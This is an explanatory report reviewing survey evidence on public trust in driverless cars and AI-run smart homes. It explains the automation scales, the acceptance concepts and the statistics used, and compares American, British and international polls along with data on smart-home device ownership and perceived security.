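# Public Trust in AI-Driven Cars and AI-Run Homes: What Surveys Find and What Drives Acceptance of Automated Driving

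## What is being compared, and what trust and acceptance mean

The basic question in surveys of public trust in automated cars and homes is how willing people are to depend on software that can hurt them when it fails, whether it drives the car they are in or controls the locks, heating and cameras where they live. Pollsters, companies and university researchers have asked this in many wordings, far more often about cars than about homes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025. Ten dealt with autonomous vehicles, and the home was not among the review's topics. However, the reviewers searched for studies that mention AI, and much smart-home research never uses the word, so the real gap is probably smaller.

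A ride in an AI-driven car lasts minutes, but a serious mistake can kill. A home system runs day and night, and its failures are more likely to mean a cold bedroom, an unlocked door or a stranger looking through a camera. People can depend on either to different degrees, so a survey answer is hard to interpret without knowing which degree the respondent had in mind.

### From driver assistance to driverless cars

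Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, using a scale that SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, launched in 2014. The table follows the plain-language version in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from PAVE, a US campaign that teaches the public about the technology.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
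| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and watches the road | Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the car ahead |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Still drives, and watches the road constantly | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control, both on at once |
| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Takes over when the system signals | A "traffic jam chauffeur" |
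| 4 | Drives, under limited conditions | Rides | A local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Rides | A driverless taxi that could go anywhere in any weather; nobody runs one |

Level 0 means no automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes warning systems, such as blind-spot alerts, from its scale because they do none of the driving.

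Levels 1 and 2 are driver-assistance features that steer or brake while a human must keep watching the road. PAVE says that you are driving when these features are on, even if your feet are off the pedals and your hands are off the wheel. A driverless car is Level 4 or 5, which means that it drives itself and no human driver is responsible for it. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must stay ready to take over. Level 3 cars are scarce, so few survey respondents will have ridden in one. Matta reports in *BYD gegen Mercedes* that Mercedes has dropped its Level 3 system from the new S-Class, and that the Chinese carmaker BYD's Level 3 licence covers only test drives.

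How much a car does on its own is a poor guide to whether it counts as driver assistance or automated driving. Mercedes now offers MB.Drive Assist Pro, a system that is meant to handle a trip from door to door once the driver enters a destination. Langness (2026), in *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD*, tried out that claim in San Francisco. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, gives its level as "2++", which does not exist on the SAE scale. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise the whole trip. Someone in the back seat might see no difference between this car and a robotaxi, a driverless car hired by the ride, but in the Mercedes the driver has to catch the system's mistakes.

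NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, avoids the term "self-driving" because people too often apply it to cars that still need a driver. It tells consumers that no car on sale is self-driving and that every car sold in the United States needs the driver's full attention. Pollsters still use the term, so one respondent may picture a neighbour's Tesla on the motorway while another pictures a car with nobody in the front seat, and both answers go into the same percentage.

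The public encounters Level 4 automation in robotaxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reached 14 US cities at the start of September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas followed within two weeks, when no operator in London yet had permission to sell driverless rides (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). Chinese companies also run robotaxis outside China. Baidu's Apollo Go has sold rides in Dubai since March, and *Letter from Mideast* (Xia, 2026) describes a ride there in one of its cars, which had no steering wheel.

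### Smart homes and AI-run homes

A smart home has connected devices, such as heating, lights, locks, cameras and speakers, that the people who live there can control from a distance or set to work automatically. For example, the lights can come on when someone gets out of bed, or an owner at the office can see a courier through the doorbell camera and unlock the door by phone. Such devices are common consumer products by late 2026, though ownership figures depend heavily on how a survey defines them. In nearly all of these cases, the device follows a command or rule that a person has given it.

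The software in an AI-run home goes further by deciding and acting by itself instead of waiting for commands. *The Adoption of Smart Systems* (Vetter, 2019), a German dissertation on why people use such technology, divides a smart system into three parts, which take in data, process it and act. A reactive device such as a thermostat also has all three parts. It measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the boiler on. Vetter calls a system "smart" when the processing part chooses between alternatives, weighing information it may have gathered for itself.

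In an ordinary smart home, the heating starts at six on a winter evening because the owner set it to. In an AI-run home, the software might find that the owner is stuck at work and that electricity gets cheaper at seven, and start the heating then. It might likewise order a part for the failing boiler and let the plumber in on Thursday. Both are commonly called smart homes, but the second requires a good deal more trust.

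Homes have no scale as widely used as the SAE levels. The nearest equivalent is an older, more general scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. It has ten levels for dividing any task between a person and a computer. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Further up, the computer suggests an action, then carries it out if the person approves, then carries it out unless the person objects in time, then acts first and reports afterwards. At the highest level, it acts and decides for itself whether to report at all. Every level could apply to a front-door lock, so a survey that asks about "AI in the home" without specifying a level will collect answers about several.

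A fair comparison between cars and homes therefore has to match how much control people hand over. Adaptive cruise control is comparable to a programmed thermostat, and a robotaxi is comparable to a house that acts without being asked. Comparing robotaxis with voice-controlled lamps would almost guarantee a finding of more trust in the home, because people hand over much less control to the lamps.

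### Trust, acceptance, intention and adoption

Surveys measure four things that are easy to run together.

Trust is willingness to depend on a system whose failure could hurt you. Acceptance is a favourable attitude to a technology, including comfort with using it or with others using it. Intention to use is whether people say they would use the technology if it were available to them. Adoption is actually buying or using it.

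A hypothetical example shows how acceptance, trust, intention and use can differ. Marta lives in San Antonio, where anyone with the app has been able to hail a driverless ride since October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). She accepts robotaxis, in that she thinks they are good for the city, especially for her older neighbours who no longer drive. But she does not trust them to cope with a child running into the road, so she would not put her grandson in one. She tells a pollster she would probably try one some day, which is recorded as intention, but by the end of the year she has not. Then one night her bus fails to come, a friend hails a Waymo, and Marta rides home in it, nervous the whole way. She has now used the technology, but her trust may be no higher than before.

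In her flat, the reverse is true. Her landlord has fitted a smart lock, which she uses several times a day. She trusts it to work, but she dislikes that a company keeps a record of when she comes and goes, and she would gladly go back to her old key. A market report would count her as an adopter, even though a survey of attitudes would count her as an opponent.

Researchers use these words inconsistently. Biały and colleagues distinguish perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust, and criticise the literature for often treating them as interchangeable. They define acceptance as a behavioural willingness to use AI, which is closer to intention to use as defined above. The wording of a survey question is therefore a much better guide to what it measures than the name the study gives the measure. For example, "Would you feel safe?" is about trust, whatever the chart's heading.

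It also matters whom or what people trust. Someone may trust the software in a car but distrust the company behind it, or trust neither and rely on the regulator. Vetter therefore measures trust in the product and trust in the manufacturer separately. More trust is not always better, because people can trust a system more than its reliability justifies. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is.

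The gap between intention and adoption is the hardest to study because it takes two different kinds of evidence. Vetter used surveys to study why people intend to use smart systems, including voice assistants and autonomous cars. To study actual use, he used a game in which players could act on a computer's forecast or ignore it. The game measures real behaviour, but a wrong guess in it has far milder consequences than a wrong turn on a motorway.

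### The technology acceptance model

Much of the academic work on both cars and homes starts from the technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis proposed in the 1980s. The model begins with perceived usefulness, which is how much a person thinks the technology would help them, and perceived ease of use, which is how little effort they think it would take. These two beliefs shape the person's attitude to the technology, attitude shapes the intention to use it, and intention leads to use. In the original version, ease of use also adds to usefulness, since people get more done with a tool that takes less effort, and usefulness also affects intention directly, since people sometimes plan to use a technology they dislike because it works.

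Davis developed the model for office software. A bad e-mail program might waste a user's afternoon, but it wouldn't injure them, and they could stop using it at any moment. Neither assumption holds for a driverless car. Sitting in the back of a driverless taxi also takes hardly any skill, and ease of use, one of the model's two starting points, can't explain much when everyone finds the car easy to use.

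Researchers therefore add factors that the model leaves out. They add perceived risk because an automated car could cause physical harm and an AI-run home could compromise privacy and security. They add trust because passengers must rely on software they cannot check. They add perceived control, meaning how far a person feels able to steer, stop or override the system, because these products are designed to take over control and many people object to that. Vetter's measures include perceived advantages and disadvantages, perceived control, the influence of other people's opinions and the two kinds of trust.

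These additions can make results harder to interpret. Trust, low perceived risk and a good attitude are closely related in people's minds, so questions meant to measure them separately may all measure the same thing. When a study finds that trust "predicts" attitude, part of the link may arise because both sets of questions measure how much people like driverless cars.

### How to read the numbers

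Opinion polls mostly report percentages, while academic studies more often report a mean on a scale. Suppose people rate the statement "I would trust this system" from 1 (disagree completely) to 6 (agree completely). The midpoint is 3.5, which nobody can choose, so everyone has to lean one way. With a mean of 3.2, the group leans slightly towards distrust. A difference of half a point between two technologies is a tenth of the scale's full range, which is noticeable but not large.

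A mean does not show how much the answers vary. If half the people answer 3 and half answer 4, the mean is 3.5. It is also 3.5 if half answer 1 and half answer 6, though they disagree much more. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean, is 0.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. A mean also describes only the people who answered. With a convenience sample, recruited because its members were easy to reach (such as students or a researcher's social media followers), the difference between two ratings by the same people may generalize to the country better than either rating does.

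A correlation describes how closely two measures move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. At 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and at +1 they rise together along an exact straight line. If interest in technology and trust in driverless cars correlate at 0.3, people who are more interested in technology tend to trust the cars more, but there are many exceptions. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, here 0.09, or 9%.

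A path coefficient is the number on one arrow of a model such as Davis's, and it too usually lies between −1 and +1. It differs from a correlation because it holds constant the other measures that point at the same target. Take these invented results, with every measure counted in standard deviations and the unexplained remainder left out:

attitude = 0.5 × usefulness + 0.2 × ease of use

intention = 0.6 × attitude

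If two people find the car equally easy to use but one rates its usefulness one standard deviation higher, the model predicts that person's attitude will be 0.5 standard deviations higher and their intention 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 standard deviations higher. People who find the car useful also tend to trust it, so adding trust to the first equation may lower the 0.5 coefficient to 0.3, even with the same survey answers. Coefficients from two studies are therefore comparable only if the models include roughly the same variables.

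The researchers decide where the arrows go. Most of these studies survey people only once, and the results fit the idea that trust makes people want to use the technology about as well as the idea that people who want to use it persuade themselves to trust it. Telling these explanations apart takes an experiment or a later survey of the same people.

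## Surveys on riding in driverless cars

In the United States and Britain, about a quarter of adults say they would be comfortable riding in a driverless car or willing to try it, and about seven in ten say they would not. Other countries range from France, where fewer than one person in five thinks such cars are safe, to Thailand, where two in three do. American pollsters have asked about this most often and in the most ways, and their headline figures vary considerably.

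### How comfortable Americans are

The most precise American figures come from Pew Research Center (2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. It asked, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" An accompanying question, on whether people ever ride in one, defined the term as "a car that drives itself without a driver", which helps to exclude cars that only assist a driver.

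In total, 23% said they would be extremely (3%), very (4%) or somewhat comfortable (16%). Another 71% said they would be not too comfortable (28%) or not at all comfortable (43%), which was the most common answer. The remaining 5% were not sure.

Pew recruits its panel by random sampling instead of taking volunteers, and it gives a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. If it had asked every adult in the country, the 23% would very probably have been between 21% and 25%. It also reversed the order of the answers for some respondents, so that people who pick the first answer would not skew the result. In *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports that few people in any age range, income level or region would feel comfortable riding in a driverless car.

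Giving up control explains only part of this discomfort. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) surveyed 1,112 US citizens in early May and found that 29% would feel safe as a passenger in a driverless car, 31% as a driver in a city with driverless cars, and 27% as a pedestrian there. Pedestrians give up no control, yet respondents would feel no safer in that position than as passengers. The drop from ordinary traffic is larger for passengers, though. While 81% feel safe as a passenger in a car with a human driver, the share is 52 points lower for a driverless car. For pedestrians, the share falls 38 points, from 65% to 27%, when driverless cars are added to the city.

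### Which roads Americans think are safest

James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, reports a Gallup poll from 1 to 16 October 2025 that asked people which mix of vehicles would make US roads safest. The most common choice was all human-operated cars (36%), followed by mostly human-operated (22%), an equal mix (21%), all driverless (13%) and mostly driverless (6%), while 3% had no opinion.

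Gallup found that 58% of respondents chose all or mostly human-operated cars, up from 47% when it asked the same question in 2018. Gallup's regular polls usually reach about 1,000 adults. Chance alone could produce a difference of about five points between two polls of that size, so the 11-point rise is too large to be due to chance.

However, the 58% includes the 22% who would allow some driverless cars. Grouping the answers differently shows that 62% of Americans think the safest roads would have at least a few driverless cars. Both figures are correct, but they could support opposite headlines. Twice as many people chose all driverless cars as chose mostly driverless. Some of those who chose all may think the danger comes from mixing driverless cars with human drivers.

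James gives the differences between groups for the strictest answer, that roads would be safest with human-operated cars only.

| | Most likely to say human-operated cars only | Least likely | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women, 42% | Men, 29% | 13 |
| Age | 65 and over, 42% | 18 to 29, 28% | 14 |
| Education | No college degree, 41% | College graduates, 26% | 15 |
| Place | Rural, 43% | Suburban, 26% | 17 |
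| Income | Lower, 48% | Higher, 22% | 26 |

The income gap is clearly the widest. These groups overlap, since people with degrees earn more and often live in suburbs, so the gaps cannot be added together and some may reflect the same difference. City residents, at 36%, were closer to rural Americans than to suburban ones, even though most robotaxis operate in cities.

### AAA's yearly readings of fear and trust

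AAA, a motoring association with more than 65 million members in North America, polls American drivers on whether they would trust a fully self-driving vehicle, would be afraid to ride in one, or are unsure.

Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported that 73% of drivers were afraid of driverless cars, up from 63% in AAA's previous poll. The share had fallen to 55% by 2022 but rose to 68% in 2023, according to CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*. Only 9% of drivers said in 2023 that they trusted the cars. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reported that the share who were afraid fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in January 2025. The share who trusted the cars was still 9% in 2024 and rose to 13% in 2025, when the remaining 26% were unsure.

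Some of these changes may be due to chance. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that for the 2025 poll, AAA interviewed 1,095 adults from a panel that represents US households and kept the answers of the 888 who qualified as drivers, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. The margin on the difference between two polls of that size is about six points. Assuming the earlier polls were similar in size, the 13-point jump in fear from 2022 to 2023 was real, while the five-point fall from 2024 to 2025 may have been chance. The rise in trust from 9% to 13% is borderline.

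AAA also leaves out about a fifth of the adults it reaches because it keeps only drivers in its sample. Some of those people cannot drive because of age or disability and might gain the most from a self-driving car.

Confusion between driver assistance and driverless cars may affect AAA's figures too. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reported that 22% of Americans in the 2023 poll expected driver-assistance systems with names like Autopilot or Pilot Assist to drive the car without supervision. Those respondents would take news about a crash with Autopilot on as news about a self-driving car, so some of the fear AAA records may be about cars that still need a driver.

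The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the association's research charity, published *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026). Over those years, drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars but more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains. Malfunction was their most common worry at every level of automation. Whatever level drivers favoured at the start, their preferences drifted towards Level 2, which still needs a driver.

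### Who is more willing

Americans differ more by sex and age when asked whether they would try a ride. Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025) reports a July 2025 survey that asked 1,542 adults how likely they would be to try a self-driving taxi service, such as Waymo, if it was available. About 45% said likely or very likely, with men at 58% and women at 31%. Only 13% of adults under 30 said "not likely at all", compared with 51% of those aged 60 and over.

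Nearly every poll that reports results by gender finds a gap between men and women. YouGov found that 23% of American men and 11% of women were comfortable with riding in a fully autonomous vehicle. In its May 2026 survey, 38% of men and 25% of women were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars. Enthusiasm fell with age, from 47% among people under 30 to 16% among those 65 and over. It was 44% in families earning $100,000 or more and 26% in those earning under $50,000.

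Democrats and Republicans feel much the same about driverless cars, even though regulating them is a live political issue. In the same YouGov survey, 31% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans were enthusiastic, and 67% and 69% were worried. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

Differences by place are harder to interpret. Marist found that 31% of people in big cities were very likely to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 14% in suburbs and 9% in rural areas. But in Gallup's poll, suburban residents were the least attached to having only human drivers on the road. One explanation is that taxis are more useful to people in cities, whatever they believe about safety, while most suburbanites have their own cars and can approve of robotaxis without wanting to use one. Neither pollster tested this.

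### Other countries

The widest international comparison comes from the International Social Survey Programme, a long-running collaboration in which research institutes in many countries ask the same questions. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed its data on roughly 42,000 adults in 29 countries. Respondents answered the question "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?" on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers counted 0 to 3 as uncomfortable, 4 to 6 as in the middle and 7 to 10 as comfortable.

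On average across the countries, 57% were uncomfortable. Americans were more uneasy than average. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable, and people in the Philippines were the most concerned. The institutes interviewed people at different times between late 2022 and early 2026. Some answered before robotaxis were common anywhere and others after, so small differences between countries may reflect when people were interviewed.

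Bautista and colleagues also estimated how much of the disagreement lies between countries. Across their three questions, which also covered surgery by robots and the loss of jobs to AI, the answer was only about 5 to 7%. More than 93% lay between people in the same country. It would be easy to conclude that countries hardly differ, but this does not follow. The usual formula for models of this kind is:

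share between countries = V / (V + 3.29)

V is the variance of the countries' typical answers, and 3.29 is the model's assumed variance among individuals. Both are on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share who are uncomfortable to the share who are not. A between-country share of 6% gives a V of 0.21, and so a standard deviation of about 0.46.

When differences between countries account for 6% of the variation, a minority can be uncomfortable in one country and two-thirds in another. A country where 57% are uncomfortable has log-odds of ln(0.57/0.43), or 0.28. A country one standard deviation higher has log-odds of 0.74, or 68%, and one that is one standard deviation lower has −0.18, or 46%. Answers to the jobs question also varied widely, with the share of worried people running from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, even though countries accounted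 for little of the variation.

The percentage is low because people within each country disagree so much. Some of that disagreement is noise, since a person who answers 3 today might well answer 5 next week, and the model counts that change as a difference between individuals.

The market-research company Ipsos found larger contrasts. In its 2026 Global Mobility Report, cited in VanNieuwkuyk's *Your Next Car Might Drive Better Than You*, 36% of consumers worldwide considered self-driving cars safe and 38% were interested in owning one. The share who considered them safe was 66% in Thailand, 62% in India and 61% in Malaysia, but 20% in Belgium and Hungary and 18% in France.

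VanNieuwkuyk takes this to mean that developing markets are more enthusiastic than mature ones, but the Philippines, the most worried country in the International Social Survey Programme, does not fit that pattern. The samples may explain part of the conflict. If Ipsos interviewed people online, as it does for most of its international surveys, its respondents in Thailand and India would be more urban and better off than the population as a whole, and such people tend to like driverless cars in American polls. VanNieuwkuyk also writes that trust is "quietly growing", but the 2026 report is the study's first edition, so it has no earlier results of its own for comparison.

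YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (November 2026) compared Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the United States. It found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Singapore was the outlier; 43% of people there had a positive opinion, according to AutoSpies' *The Brits Lead The World In Detesting Self Driving Cars* (2026).

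Press reports differ on what the 73% means. AutoSpies links it to allowing driverless cars on British roads, whereas *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) describes people uncomfortable about riding in one and adds that they fear job losses most. YouGov (2026) asked about riding and allowing separately in an earlier poll of 5,168 British adults on 29 January 2026. When asked how willing they would be "to be a passenger in a fully driverless car" if such cars were allowed, 23% were willing and 68% unwilling. When asked whether the cars should be allowed on British roads at all, 20% said yes and 62% said no.

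British answers on riding in driverless cars closely match American ones. From most to least willing, the British figures were 7%, 16%, 25% and 43%. Pew's American figures, from most to least comfortable, were 7%, 16%, 28% and 43%, with "extremely" and "very" comfortable combined. One poll measured willingness and the other comfort, so the match is partly luck, but the two publics are unlikely to be very far apart.

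A more direct comparison suggests that Britons are modestly more negative than Americans about driverless taxis. YouGov asked about 1,000 adults in each country the same questions. Among Americans, 74% had little or no trust in driverless taxis, 53% would not feel comfortable in one under any circumstances, and 78% would choose a human driver at the same price and convenience. The British figures were 79%, 59% and 85%, five to seven points higher. Because the same people in each country answered all three questions, the three gaps are not independent evidence of a difference.

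Londoners, who are among the first in Britain to see robotaxis on their streets, are somewhat less negative. London Datastore reports that in June 2026 polling, 29% supported introducing robotaxis, 42% were opposed, and 29% were likely to use them. The biggest concern, named by 48%, was how the cars would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies.

Many of the same Londoners have no objection to automated trains. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most would be comfortable on a self-driving train or Tube, especially with a member of staff on board. The Docklands Light Railway has run such trains in London since 1987. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split in the United States, where comfort with automated trains rose while comfort with automated cars fell. People who reject driverless cars are therefore not rejecting automated transport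 in general. Trains run on their own tracks and meet fewer surprises, and riders in some cities have had decades to get used to automated ones.

### How the wording changes the headline

The results of American polls depend heavily on the question asked. The table shows six results from polls taken between January 2025 and May 2026. Public opinion probably shifted a little over those 16 months, but not by enough to explain the differences between the results.

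| Source and date | What people judged | Unfavourable | Favourable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puma (AAA), January 2025, drivers only | Whether they would trust or fear a self-driving vehicle | 61% afraid | 13% trust | 26% |
| Marist Poll, July 2025 | How likely they were to try a self-driving taxi | 56% not likely | 45% likely | none |
| James (Gallup), October 2025 | Which mix of cars makes roads safest | 58% all or mostly human-operated | 19% all or mostly driverless | 24% |
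| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | How comfortable they would be riding | 71% not too or not at all | 23% at least somewhat | 5% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Which is safer to ride in now | 65% a car with an average human driver | 7% a driverless car | 27% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Whether they would want to ride | 55% would not | 36% would, or already have | 10% |

The unfavourable figures range from 55% to 71%, and the favourable ones from 7% to 45%. Almost any poll will show that most Americans are against riding in driverless cars, but the share who are for it depends heavily on the poll.

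Much of that spread comes from how pollsters classify lukewarm people. Someone who would ride in a robotaxi but feel nervous can tell Pew they are "somewhat comfortable", which counts towards the 23%. AAA's choices are trust, fear and being unsure, and the same person would probably not choose trust. If Pew counted only people who were extremely or very comfortable, its favourable figure would drop to 7%, below AAA's 13%.

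Safety questions also produce low favourable figures because they compare the driverless car with a human driver. In YouGov's May survey, 7% of Americans thought a driverless car currently safer to ride in than a car driven by an average person. When the comparison was with the respondent's own driving, 72% chose their own driving and 8% chose the driverless car. A person can think a driverless car slightly more dangerous than a human driver and still find it safe enough for a short trip.

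YouGov put these questions to a single sample, so the answers show the minimum share of people who hold such mixed views. Some 36% would want to ride or already have, but only 19% thought the driverless car safer than the average driver (7%) or saw no difference (12%). Even if all of that 19% were among the 36%, that leaves 17% of all respondents, nearly half of the 36%, who would want to ride or have ridden without saying that the car is as safe as a human driver. Only 29% said they would feel safe as a passenger, so at least 7% would want to ride or have ridden without saying they would feel safe.

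People answer more favourably when a question asks for little commitment. Marist asked about trying a taxi, which could mean a single five-minute trip, and named a brand that many people know from the news. It also reported no "not sure" group. YouGov asked a similar question about wanting to ride, but 10% were not sure. Excluding them raises YouGov's favourable share from 36% to 40%, which closes about half of the nine-point gap with Marist.

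Comfort with driverless taxis also depends on the weather. In a YouGov poll, 11% of Americans said they would be comfortable riding in one in any conditions, and another 29% only in good weather. The combined 40% is nearly twice the 22% who said they would trust a driverless taxi a great deal or a fair amount.

People can also oppose driverless cars for reasons other than fear for their own safety. In YouGov's May survey, job loss for human drivers tied with technical malfunctions as the most commonly cited disadvantage of driverless taxis, at 59% each. Answers about whether the cars should be allowed will reflect both worries, while answers about feeling safe in the back seat should mostly reflect worry about malfunctions.

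For these reasons, "61% of drivers are afraid" and "45% of adults would try one" can both be true. If both figures described the same people, at least 6% would be afraid but likely to try one anyway, and the real overlap is probably much larger.

### What has moved since 2018

Gallup's polls suggest that Americans have become more doubtful about the safety of driverless cars relative to human drivers. The share who thought all or mostly driverless cars would be safest fell from 28% in 2018 to 19% in 2025. Gallup asked the same question both times, so wording cannot explain the change. About a quarter favoured an equal mix or had no opinion in both years, so the net shift was from driverless cars to human drivers. Gallup interviewed different people each time and cannot say who changed their mind.

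In AAA's surveys, fear of riding in driverless cars rose from 63% to 73% in a 2018 poll taken shortly after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It fell to 55% by 2022, climbed again the next year and was 61% in 2025. The drop since 2018 therefore leaves fear about where it was before that poll.

Personal willingness has hardly changed. In both Gallup polls, 19% of Americans said they would own or lease a driverless car, even though more people now expect such cars to be common soon. In Britain, Pheby (2021) reported in *Are Brits comfortable with self-driving cars?* that 73% would be uncomfortable as a passenger, and YouGov published the same figure for unease in November 2026.

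HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don’t Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a new analysis of answers that Pew's panel gave in late 2021, when more than 60% said they would probably or definitely avoid riding in a driverless car. In 2026, Pew found that 71% were uncomfortable. These figures cannot establish a trend because the first question measured intention and the second measured comfort.

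YouGov's American surveys provide the best evidence that attitudes toward driverless cars have recently warmed. In September 2025, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) found that 25% of US citizens were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars. When YouGov asked the same question in May 2026, the figure was 32%. Chance could explain a difference of about five points between samples of this size, so the seven-point rise is probably real. Two surveys eight months apart are too few to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary response to favorable news.

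In the May survey, 38% of Americans thought that driverless cars in the US were safer than five years earlier, and 22% thought they were less safe. When YouGov asked which would be safer to ride in 50 years from now, 34% chose a car with an average human driver, 30% chose a driverless car and 26% were not sure. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars but tend to believe that they will one day be as safe as cars with human drivers.

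## Surveys on letting AI run the home

No pollster appears to have asked a representative sample whether they would let AI run their home and published the wording of the question. The best-known figure, that one American in three would trust a home run entirely by AI, comes from a home-warranty company that did not publish its question. Better surveys exist on the related subjects of which devices people own and what worries them about those devices.

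Polls often don't distinguish between owning a connected device, letting it act by itself, and being willing to let AI run the whole home. Owning a device is weak evidence that someone would hand over the whole home.

### Who owns smart-home devices

In the February 2026 Pew survey that also asked about comfort in driverless cars, 35% of US adults said they had a smart speaker, 18% an AI doorbell, 13% an AI vacuum and 11% an AI thermostat (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

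Pew's thermostat questions separated AI features from ordinary ones. Pew first asked whether people had a thermostat of any kind, and 90% did. It then explained that some thermostats learn a household's heating and cooling habits and adjust the temperature themselves, and asked whether theirs was one. Of the people with a thermostat, 13% said yes and 4% were not sure. For smart speakers, Pew gave the Amazon Echo and Apple HomePod as examples and did not mention AI, so the 35% includes people who only ever ask their speaker to play the radio.

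Press reports give much higher figures. In September 2026, Direct Message News' *Smart home tech is widespread in the US* (2026) repeated a OnePoll finding that more than eight in ten American homes contain smart technology. According to IoT M2M Council's *Householders embrace smart homes but not at any price*, OnePoll interviewed 5,000 homeowners online in October 2025 for Vivint, which sells smart-home systems. The poll left out renters, about a third of US households, so its result does not describe American homes in general.

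The *Smart Home Trends Survey* (2025) from American Home Shield, a warranty company, puts ownership even higher, at 93% of Americans. At the low end, *Survey on Smart Home Users' Security and Privacy Perceptions and Actions* (Haney, Acar and colleagues, 2025) cites a market-research estimate that 45% of US households with internet had at least one smart-home device in 2024.

Differing definitions explain part of this spread. In Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2024), only 4% of 2,130 US adults reported owning none of the internet-connected devices listed, but the list included smartphones (owned by 85%) and smart TVs (74%). Definitions cannot explain the differences for single devices.

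| Device | AHS, December 2024 | Consumer Reports, December 2024 | Gottfried and colleagues (Pew), February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker | 73% | 38% | 35% |
| Video or AI doorbell | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Security camera | 50% | 27% | not asked |
| Smart thermostat | 43% | 22% | 11% |
| Robot vacuum | 29% | 14% | 13% |

In the same month, AHS found ownership rates about twice as high as Consumer Reports did for every device. AHS seems to have calculated some of these rates among device owners only, but that makes little difference because 93% of its sample owned a device. Consumer Reports used a panel that represents the US population. AHS does not explain how it recruited its 1,006 respondents, who probably included an unusual number of gadget enthusiasts.

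Consumer Reports and Pew report similar figures for speakers and robot vacuums. Their figures for thermostats differ because Consumer Reports asked about internet-connected thermostats and Pew asked about ones that use AI. Perhaps half of the connected thermostats in American homes only follow the settings people choose, though some owners may not know that theirs learns.

Americans in their 30s and 40s are the most likely to have smart speakers, doorbells and thermostats, according to Pew Research Center's *People in their 30s and 40s* (2026), while enthusiasm for driverless cars is highest among people under 30. Many people in their 20s rent or live with their parents and can't choose their own thermostat, so ownership figures partly reflect who has a house to equip.

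### Letting devices act by themselves

Pew's data give a rough idea of how many people already let a device act without asking them. Just over a tenth of adults have a learning thermostat, which changes the temperature on its own, and just over a tenth have a robot vacuum, which works out its own route. The AI doorbell in Pew's question only recognises a person or package and sends an alert, so a human still decides whether to open the door. Price and housing, as well as distrust, keep some people from owning these devices, so the share willing to let a device act is probably higher.

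Surveys that ask directly whether people would let a lock, a boiler or a camera act without permission are hard to find. The closest official evidence comes from Haney and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, who surveyed 401 Americans who used smart-home devices. They randomly assigned each person to answer questions about one type of device that person used: lighting, thermostats, voice assistants, sensors (such as smoke and leak detectors) or security devices (locks, cameras and video doorbells). They asked whether people thought the devices were secure and private, which is part of trust, but not how much people would let the devices do on their own.

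People were most confident about their security devices, which 80% thought were secure and 70% thought protected their privacy. The figures were 70% and 61% for sensors, and 35% and 39% for voice assistants. Only about 80 people answered for each kind of device, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to 11 points. Chance could explain why security devices ranked above sensors, but not the 45-point gap in perceived security between security devices and voice assistants.

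People have more confidence in a camera than in a speaker, possibly because a person who buys a camera wants it to watch. Another possible reason is that owners of security devices take more precautions, such as setting a password. They took an average of 3.0, compared with 2.0 for owners of voice assistants and 1.8 for owners of thermostats. Owners of security devices also said more often than owners of lights or voice assistants that they trusted the manufacturer to protect their privacy.

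Thermostat owners took few precautions for a different reason. They were more likely than owners of lights or voice assistants to think hackers would not target them.

Haney and colleagues collected these answers in February 2022, before chatbots became household products. They included only people who already used the devices, so the sample left out anyone who had refused to buy them out of distrust.

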